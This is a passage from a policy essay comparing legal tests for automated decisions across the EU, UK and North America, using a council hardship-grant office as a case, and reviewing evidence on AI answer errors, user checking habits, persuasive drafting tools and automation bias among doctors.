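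The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted a position when EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, described the next steps. Until those talks produce a law, Article 22 applies as it stands.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

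British law used to contain the same Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The new text keeps the word "solely" but defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

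The legal consequences of the test have changed more than the test itself. The GDPR forbids significant automated decisions, with exceptions, while the UK now permits most of them if the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The main remaining restriction applies to sensitive data, such as health information. An organisation can use such data in a significant automated decision only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

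Hardship applications often mention illness. If a council believes its tool only supports decisions, but its officer approves whatever the tool proposes, the council could be making automated decisions on health data without having checked whether the law allows this.

The same section of the Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had a chance to approve, refuse or affect them. In the arrangement where the hardship officer's letters go out at five o'clock unless she stops them, her unused chance to stop a letter would be enough under that test to keep the decision from counting as entirely automated. It almost certainly would not be enough under Article 22A, which requires her to be involved in taking the decision, not just able to stop it.

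With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in certain cases. A government could use this power to settle a hard case like the hardship officer's summary, or to declare a very light check sufficient.

The ICO's draft guidance, published in March 2026, is the most detailed reading of Article 22A so far. Under this guidance, the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data and factors, and have the power to change the decision in time. This applies to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement either.

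In one of the draft's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags that an employee has often been late, and the human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as a decision with meaningful human involvement, although the manager would never have looked at the record without the flag. The ICO evidently gives less weight to who or what selects a case than to who considers the evidence afterwards.

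ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), another part of the draft, gives a contrasting example of a hospital system that sorts arriving patients into categories of urgency, which the hospital uses to triage them. If no human is meaningfully involved in the triage, this is automated decision-making, even though doctors will later make every decision about treatment. Putting people in order can itself be a significant decision when some of them then wait longer for something they urgently need.

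The same page mentions summaries once, saying that a generative AI summary of a meeting will usually fall outside the rules because it is unlikely to have a significant effect on anyone. That reason is specific to meetings, so it offers little reassurance to a council that summarises applications for money. The draft doesn't settle whether an official who reads only the summary has taken "the relevant data" into account. The case of the applicant with £1,400 in a notice account depends on that question, because the officer never saw the bank's letter, which was relevant.

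The draft is also unclear about fixed rules. In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a rule set by a human makes no decision of its own, as when a shop's software rejects a type of payment card the business has chosen not to accept. Norfolk's hardship scheme used fixed rules to check eligibility, so on this reasoning the council could say that people made the awards when they wrote the rules. Yet the draft also treats approving or refusing a benefit as a legal effect, and does not count work at the design stage as human involvement. A cautious council would treat the awards as automated decisions, because a rule that evaluates an applicant's finances has little in common with one that checks the type of card.

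None of this guidance is final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. In August, Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), from an international law firm, still described the guidance as a draft, and on 13 November the regulator's report on online advertising, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), listed its AI and automated decision-making guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due as well. It should carry more weight, since Arnold & Porter explain that courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. (The regulator itself has changed in the meantime: a new Information Commission has replaced the ICO, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).)

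LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths for London's public bodies, separates two purposes of human review that organisations easily confuse. Human review can determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law can require it once a decision is automated. An official who reconsiders a refusal after the applicant complains provides a safeguard, but the original refusal remains automated.

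### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The GDPR applies to decisions, so lawyers have to look at what happened in a case or type of case. The EU's AI Act applies to systems, mostly according to the purpose their providers intended. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating whether people are eligible for public benefits, helping authorities examine asylum claims, and filtering job applications. Among other duties, the provider of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it.

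A system stays on this list even if a person makes the final decision. Several entries explicitly describe assistance, and the Act requires human oversight of the systems on the list. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person's meaningful involvement takes the decision outside Article 22.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a system with a listed use from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or carry out a task that prepares for an assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. A provider who relies on the exemption must document why it applies.

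The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, give examples. Sorting incoming documents into categories is a narrow procedural task. Polishing the language of a finished document counts as improving completed work. Preparatory tasks include handling files with software that indexes, searches or processes text, and translating initial documents. A tool that searches the council's policy for the officer would easily fit among these examples, if it counted as a listed use at all.

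"Processes text" could also describe a tool that summarises an applicant's file, and a provider would no doubt prefer that reading. The phrase about materially influencing the outcome makes it difficult. A summary is preparatory in that it comes before the assessment, but it has influenced the outcome if another fair summary would have led to a different result. Defenders of information-tool policies can therefore cite "preparatory" in the exemption, while critics can cite "materially influencing", and the provider makes the first judgement about which prevails.

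The list goes further for courts. Annex III includes systems intended to assist a judicial authority "in researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to the facts. Research is preparatory work, so if everything that precedes a judgment were exempt, the entry would cover almost nothing. The exemption therefore has to be narrower for judges than the word "preparatory" suggests. The recitals contrast these systems with purely ancillary administration, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff. There could still be a good argument for exempting a plain search engine for case law, but the argument would be poor for a tool that reads the parties' submissions and explains how the law applies to them.

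The emphasis on intended purpose can treat similar uses differently. A company that sells a research assistant to courts has to consider the high-risk duties, but a judge who pastes the same question into a general chatbot is using a system whose provider probably never intended it for courts. The Act partly addresses this, because anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. That rule could apply to a court service that adopts a chatbot for legal research, but it is less clear that it would apply to one judge who uses a chatbot informally.

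These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved amendments that maintain the law's risk-based approach, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The member states gave their final approval later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The amendments postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An EU council that buys a ranking tool this winter therefore has about a year before the high-risk rules apply to such tools, though the GDPR applies to its use from the first day.

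### North American tests

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to tools that replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The rules define substantial replacement as using a tool's output to make a decision without human involvement, so the phrase covers less than its wording suggests. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses' duties under the rules begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo.

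An earlier draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, for example by supplying a score that served as a key factor. The regulator dropped those words, so a Californian lender falls outside the rules if a competent employee properly reviews each application, even if the decision usually follows the score. The rules apply to larger businesses, not public bodies, and only to certain decisions, including those about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care.

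New York City's hiring law, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, a tool is covered if its score counts for 40% of the decision and an interview and a work sample count for 30% each. Candidates may notice no difference if all three count equally, but the tool would no longer be covered.

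The output must also be simplified, meaning a score, category, recommendation or ranking. A prose summary of a CV is none of these, so it can fall outside the law even when it determines whether a candidate gets an interview. Covered employers must commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because each employer decides how much weight its tool carries and outsiders cannot check.

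Colorado chose the widest wording in the United States. Its AI Act of 2024 covered systems that make a consequential decision or are "a substantial factor" in making one. Despite the word "substantial", a factor qualified if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it could alter the outcome. The definition, which roughly matches what the critics argue, expressly included content about a person used as a basis for the decision. A summary of an applicant's file fits that description well, even if the official who reads it is conscientious.

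Employers and software companies objected to the Act's breadth and cost, and Colorado has been revising it since. Lawmakers first moved its start from February to 30 June 2026. The state then drafted a replacement, set to start in January 2027, that applies when a tool's output materially influences the decision. The change of wording matters for summaries because a sentence in a summary may be capable of altering an outcome without having had much influence on it.

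An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets the test for American federal agencies. A use of AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, for instance on someone's access to housing, credit or government services. Human oversight doesn't by itself remove a use from this category. A principal basis is less than the sole basis and more than one factor among many, so the agency has to judge how much its staff rely on the output.

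Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, so having a person make the final decision does not exempt a system. It covers assessments that feed into an administrative decision as well as the decision itself. Before using such a system, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. At the two highest levels, which cover the most serious decisions, a person must make the final decision.

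### The grant office under eight tests

The hardship office can use its tool in three ways. In the first, the tool only finds the relevant passages in the guidance and the council's policy, and the officer reads each file, decides, and writes the letter herself. In the second, the tool summarises the file and drafts an award or a refusal. The officer reads the summary and the draft, opens the file if something looks odd, and signs. In the third, the tool scores all 200 applicants for need and ranks them, and the council has money for 120. The officer can move anyone up or down before she approves the list, but she opens few files.

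Only the UK test applies to an English council, so the table is written as if each law covered the office. For California, this means imagining a lender deciding on loans, and for New York City, an employer choosing candidates.

| Law and operative words | Search only | Summary plus draft | Ranking plus sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR: "based solely on automated processing" | Doesn't apply | Applies if she doesn't really consider the case | Probably applies, given SCHUFA |
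| UK GDPR: "no meaningful human involvement" | Doesn't apply | Unclear if she reads only the summary | Applies to files she hasn't considered |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027: listed use, unless "not materially influencing the outcome" | Exempt, or not a listed use | Arguable | Applies, because the tool profiles people |
| California, from January 2027: "substantially replace" | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply if she reviews the output and other relevant information | Applies if she approves without that review |
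| New York City: "substantially assist or replace" | Doesn't apply | Not to the summary; possibly to a drafted rejection | Applies if the ranking outweighs every other criterion |
| Colorado, 2024 wording: "a substantial factor" | Probably doesn't apply | Applies | Applies |
| US federal agencies: "principal basis" | Doesn't apply | Depends how much she relies on it | Applies |
| Canada: "assists or replaces" | Probably doesn't apply | Applies | Applies |

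The search-only version is outside nearly every test, which supports the defenders' view that looking up a rule is different from deciding a case. The main exception would be if the officer were a judge in the EU, since a tool made to help judges research and interpret the law could be high-risk. The result also depends on the tool searching general rules and not the applicant's papers. If it searched the applicant's file for "savings" and returned the balance but not the bank's letter, it would be selecting facts about the applicant, and the answer in Canada or Colorado could change.

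Every test can cover the ranking version, but the officer's conduct matters only under some of them. If she opened all 200 files and reached her own view on each, the decisions would probably fall outside the UK and Californian tests. Her review would make no difference under the AI Act, which treats the tool as high-risk because of its purpose and because it profiles people. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, her review would matter if it led her to depart from the ranking where it was wrong, but it would matter much less if low-ranked applicants still lost almost every time.

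The laws differ most in the middle column, where most information-tool policies also operate. Suppose the summary of the broken-boiler file again leaves out the bank's letter, the draft is a refusal, and the officer thinks about it carefully for eleven minutes before she signs. Colorado's law, in its 2024 wording, covers the summary because it could have altered the outcome, regardless of how carefully she thought. New York City's law doesn't cover the summary, however decisive it was, because it isn't a score or a ranking, but it might cover the draft refusal as a recommendation in the form of a letter. In California, a court would want to know whether she reviewed other relevant information, and eleven minutes on the summary alone might not be enough.

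The UK result is the least certain of these, and the only one that matters for an English council. The officer had authority, discretion and time to think, and she used all three. If meaningful involvement depends only on her effort and power, she made the decision to refuse, and the rules on automated decisions don't apply. If it also depends on whether she saw the relevant facts, the rules may well apply without the council knowing. Parts of the draft guidance support each reading. The final version could settle the point with one worked example of an official who decides from a summary.

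The breadth of each test is easier to understand in light of its consequences. Meeting the test in Article 22 of the GDPR triggers a prohibition, so a court that applied it to every summary that influences a decision would forbid much ordinary office work. Canada can include systems that only assist a human because the first consequence is an assessment, and the duties increase with the stakes. Britain has kept a test about as narrow as the GDPR's but replaced most of the prohibition with safeguards. The original reason for a narrow test is therefore weaker there, since the duties a council avoids by adding a reviewer to an automated process are mainly to inform people and hear their objections.

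## Is an AI answer the same as a search result?

A tool that only searches falls outside nearly every legal test for automated decisions, so it matters whether an AI answer counts as a search result. In spring 2026, two German courts considered this question for AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its list of links, and reached different conclusions four days apart.

In the Munich case, someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". The overview began with "Yes" and connected the publisher with firms behind subscription traps. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), none of the linked pages made that connection, and the first one didn't mention the publisher at all. The court held that the overview was Google's own content, partly because it had its own wording and structure, but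 mainly because it contained claims that existed nowhere else. The searcher may not have thought of the word "scam", because LG München I (2026), the judgment itself, notes as undisputed that Google's autocomplete suggested the search to people who typed the company's name.

A perfume company objected to Google's AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) refused to ban the answers because, in its view, Google does not steer their content and only provides the technical means of presenting other people's material. The court regarded the answers as a "new search result format", according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*.

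The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin court applied trade mark law, which asks whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and the case did not depend on whether the AI had made anything up. The Munich court had to settle who is responsible for a damaging falsehood. It is consistent to hold that an answer resembles a search result while it reports what the pages contain, and stops resembling one when it adds something. The difficulty for a user is that both kinds of answer look the same. (Google told Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) that it would appeal the Munich ruling, which it says concerns "specific and narrowly defined errors".)

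### Five steps between question and answer

Suppose the hardship officer asks a tool that searches the council's documents, "Can I pay someone whose savings are in a notice account?" The tool responds in a few seconds. It has already split the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and, in many designs, converted each passage into a long list of numbers that roughly represents its subject, so passages about similar things have similar numbers.

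| Step | What happens | What can go wrong | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A model turns her question into one or more searches | "Notice account" becomes "savings", and the detail disappears | Often nothing, though some tools list their searches |
| Ranking | The software scores passages against those searches | The exception for money out of reach comes eleventh | Usually nothing |
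| Selection | The tool gives the model the top passages, say eight | The exception never reaches the model | At most, a list of the documents it used |
| Generation | The model writes an answer | "May" becomes "should", or a rule from the previous fund slips in | The finished text, with no sign of the change |
| Citation | The tool attaches links to sentences | A link leads to a real document that doesn't support the sentence | The link, which she can open |

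A search engine also performs the first two steps. It corrects spelling, adds synonyms and ranks everything it finds, and users rarely know how. The two are similar up to this point, though searching by meaning, the newer technique, has an advantage. A keyword search of an applicant's file for "savings" would miss a bank letter that mentions only "your 60-day account", whereas a search by meaning may well find it. But a tool can search by meaning and return a list of passages, so this advantage is a reason to improve search, not to have a model write the answer.

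AI answers and search results differ first in how passages are selected. In a list of links, the passage ranked eleventh is on the second page, where a persistent officer can still find it. If a model writes its answer from eight passages, the eleventh is absent from what the officer reads.

A model can also add a claim by combining two true ones. Suppose officers must take savings into account under one passage and refuse applicants who can meet the need themselves under another. The model might write that an applicant with savings can meet the need herself and that the officer should refuse her. Neither passage contains that rule, but the answer correctly links to both, and an officer who skims them may think they confirm it.

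Small losses at each step add up. If each of the first four steps preserved the exception 95% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, the exception would reach the officer in about 81% of answers (0.95⁴). Real tools can do better because current models often search several times, reading the results in between. This recovers much of what a single search would miss, although the models can still stop too early.

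Citations are supposed to make up for this, but they can also be faulty. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang checked the answers of four early products. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and roughly a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Those rates are too old to apply to current products, but the fault was still present in January 2026, when the Munich overviews listed an irrelevant article as their first source.

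### Errors in news and legal answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) carried out with the BBC and other public broadcasters, is one of the largest tests of AI answers. Journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They judged 3,000 answers against their own expertise and sources, without knowing which assistant had written them (DW, 2025).

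AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did much worse than the other three assistants. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant answered about the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

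Many of the answers counted in the 45% had accurate content but faulty sourcing, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half of AI answers were false, though it is often quoted that way. Faulty sourcing still matters to an official, because a bad link removes her only means of checking the sentence quickly. The study also had no comparison group of people who answered the same questions from ordinary search results, so it can't show whether using an assistant is worse than spending an hour, or three minutes, with a search engine.

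The results are also getting old. The EBU found improvements over the BBC's first study, done only months earlier, and the companies have since replaced their models. Yet Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the study on the same scale.

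Several smaller studies looked at other faults. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) found a pattern of chatbots getting the facts right but failing on context and judgement, which lends some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (Euronews, 2026) covers a test by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. *AI Information Map* (Media and Journalism Research Center, 2026) examines which sources ten AI systems show to people who ask about public affairs in Hungary. These studies focus more on ranking and selection than on generation, which makes sense as the models improve, because an answer can faithfully report a poorly chosen source.

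Legal research is closer to an official's work, and the evidence there is more mixed. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. These tools search the companies' own collections before answering. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. GPT-4, the general model they tested without a legal database, hallucinated more often, so retrieval helped.

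That test dates from 2024. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared four AI products with lawyers who worked without generative AI, and all four products scored higher overall. The news study has no such comparison, and this one favours the defenders of information-tool policies. But a benchmark question usually includes everything relevant, while in the officer's case someone has to realise that the notice period matters before anyone can ask about it.

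### When a model does not know

When a search engine finds nothing useful, it returns an empty page or irrelevant documents, so the user can see that it has failed. A language model can write a confident answer even when it lacks the information. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens by asking models thousands of hard factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business.

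In November 2026 it gave GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, a "hallucination rate" of 59%, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the rate as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

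The rate is calculated only from the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30 and declines or only partly answers the remaining 12.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Together with figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), these scores imply the following approximate results for four other leading models.

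| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

The last column is the most useful for an official deciding how far to trust an answer she has already received. Claude Fable 5.2 has a much higher hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also answers far more questions correctly, so the gap in reliability between their answers is smaller than those rates suggest. A low hallucination rate alone proves little, since a model that declined every question would score zero. Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, among the lowest, at 8%.

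The hallucination rate can fall a long way. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that on an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore answered about 37 in every 100 questions wrongly. The versions are not strictly comparable, because the later one leaves out questions that had become too easy.

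These tests measure recall. The officer's tool works from documents, so it should make far fewer errors on questions those documents cover. The test results are more relevant when retrieval fails. If no passage in the model's input covers notice accounts, a model that tends to guess may state a rule from its training in the same tone as the sentences that have a source.

Omissions need separate tests. In a set of questions about software code, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts. Its score on those questions fell by 14 points, even though its overall result improved. Questions about code are very different from hardship files, but a council that upgrades its tool still can't assume that a model that is better overall is also better at including everything important.

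### Who opens the sources

These faults would matter less if people checked the answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When an AI summary appeared, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a source inside the summary in about 1% of searches with a summary, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*.

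PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports that Google called the methodology flawed and the sample of searches skewed. Google has a point about the comparison, because it chooses which searches get a summary, and those may be questions that people can settle without opening a page. An experiment that hid the summaries from a random half of users would show how much of the gap the summaries cause. This objection applies less to the 1% figure, which doesn't depend on a comparison.

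Pew's data also support a reply to the critics, because people opened none of the ordinary results in about 85% of searches that produced no AI summary. Many of them presumably found what they wanted in the short extracts or typed another query. If the officer would otherwise only glance at the top of a results page, using an AI answer instead loses less than it might seem.

People who use chatbots don't seem to check much either. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Officials may check more, because they have a duty to get things right and may have to defend the result, but they may also check less when they are short of time. No one should assume either without looking at the tool's records of which links staff open.

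*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people researched and compared products using either a search engine or a language model. Those using the model finished faster, asked fewer questions and enjoyed the task more. They chose about as accurately as the search engine users when the model's information was reliable, but many also relied on it when it was wrong and chose badly.

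In a second experiment, the researchers coloured the parts of the answer where the model's confidence was lower, and people noticed considerably more of the errors. A council could ask its supplier for something similar, although colour can't mark an exception that the answer leaves out.

An accurate answer may also leave people with a shallower understanding. Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who used the summary wrote shorter and less original advice, even when the underlying facts were the same. The researchers think that choosing and combining sources is part of how people learn. This hardly matters for a one-off question about a deadline, but an officer who has to apply a new fund's rules to 200 people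 in different circumstances probably needs to have read those rules.

### Writing that moves opinion

Most information-tool policies also let AI draft text. A search result may give an official an idea, but it doesn't suggest wording as she writes. To test the effect of such suggestions, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text for one side.

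People with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those without it, as judged by 500 other participants who read the posts. Their own opinions had also moved in that direction in a survey afterwards, so the result is hard to explain as people lazily accepting text they didn't agree with.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts among 2,582 people who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. Most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. The same arguments had a weaker effect when presented as a fixed list than when suggested during writing. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, made no real difference.

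These experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased, and the writers had nothing at stake. Researchers also measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the shift may have faded by the next day. No one has shown that a council's drafting tool moves its officers towards refusal. But rules that forbid AI to recommend an outcome while allowing it to help with the reasons depend on the officer having decided before she starts to write, and the results challenge that assumption. Many people work out what they think by writing, and judges and caseworkers sometimes change a decision when they find they can't justify it in writing. A tool that always produces fluent reasons could keep them from noticing the problem.

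Ordinary search engines also influence opinion, though. The best-known evidence comes from Epstein and Robertson (2015), who ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine, which showed some of them pages favouring one candidate at the top of the results. Such rankings could shift preferences by 20% or more, often without people noticing.

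The 20% is relative to the number of people who favoured the candidate at the start. If 50 people out of 100 favoured her before searching and 60 did afterwards, the shift is 20%, or ten percentage points. That is still a large effect for a change in the order of links. Anyone who objects to AI answers because they steer people should also object to search rankings, and defenders of information-tool policies can fairly ask why nobody wrote a policy on Google.

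People can resist the influence of a ranking more easily than that of a draft. In later experiments, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues warned people that the ranking was biased. The shift fell from 39% to 22%, and to 14% with a more detailed warning, and people spent more time on lower-ranked results. They had other results to look at, while the writers in Williams-Ceci's experiments had only their own thoughts and the next suggestion. This may explain the difference, though the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. It is consistent with what happens at the selection step, where a list keeps the lower-ranked material and a generated answer drops it.

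### Pointers and substitutes

An AI answer is most like a search result when the officer uses it to find the source. She asks where the guidance deals with savings, the tool links to a paragraph, and she reads it. If the generated text is wrong, she loses a minute. A council can encourage this use by making the tool show the original wording above the answer, or by requiring staff to open the document, as the Home Office intended with its asylum search tool.

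The comparison with a search result holds less well when the AI's answer replaces the source passage, because the officer then depends on steps she can't see. How much this matters depends on the question. A paraphrase usually preserves a date or an amount, but it often distorts a rule that has exceptions or depends on the difference between "may" and "must", and these are the rules that give an officer discretion.

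For some questions about an applicant's file, whether an AI answer is like a search result depends on what the answer is. Suppose the officer asks whether anything in the file shows that the applicant can't access her £1,400. If the tool answers yes and links to the bank's letter on page nine, the officer can confirm it in seconds, as with a search result. If it answers no, it has no page to link to, and someone has to read the whole file to confirm the answer.

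A keyword search can fail in the same way, since a file with no results for "savings" may still contain something relevant. But the officer knows which word the software looked for and can try "notice" or "account" next. After a generated "no", she may not know what the tool searched for or which pages the model received. An information-tool policy could reasonably let staff act on a "yes" once they have read the page it cites, but require them to read the file themselves before refusing someone because of a "no".

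## Do people with the final say exercise judgement?

A rule requiring an officer to read the file before refusing someone helps only if she forms her own view of it. Researchers can test whether people do this by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Most of these experiments have been done with doctors, because a scan or a written case can have a known right answer.

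Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan was shown with a rating that the radiologists thought came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

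| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. The least experienced were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how serious a scan was.

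The gap between the columns overstates the harm from bad advice, because every scan came with a suggestion and nobody knows how the radiologists would have done without one. If the very experienced group would have rated 65% of scans correctly alone, the correct suggestions added about 17 points and the wrong ones took away about 20. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep using a product that was wrong on 30% of scans. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the radiologists were responding to a simulation rather than a tool in use.

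A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes the missing comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. On the scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the annotations and in only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The false alarms seem not to have swayed the very experienced readers, although 30 readings per group implies only about three people in each.

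People can also resist a tool on one question and follow it on another. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a 2026 simulation in which trainee radiologists saw a language model's wrong estimates of a patient's risk. The estimates had no significant effect on how accurately the trainees categorised the scans. But in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3%.

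Most information-tool policies focus on checking facts. An officer could confirm every fact in a summary, as these trainees confirmed what was in the scan, and still take the action the tool's wording implied.

### A chatbot that doctors could ignore

The radiologists saw a suggestion whether they wanted one or not, whereas staff under an information-tool policy usually choose when to ask. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in summer 2025, in which doctors could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of them did so. The 44 participants had each completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically, and had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

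The researchers gave half of the doctors recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received unaltered recommendations. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other doctors.

The errors affected only three of the six cases, so the average difference of 14 points understates their effect on those cases. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. The trial compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better with no chatbot.

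*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that addresses this question. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold. The same review reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. This is a concern for summaries, because their omissions are hard to find.

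Other trials have found doctors relying on AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half of the physicians use a language model. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who had only conventional resources. The physicians with the model either disregarded its good answers or failed to get good answers from it.

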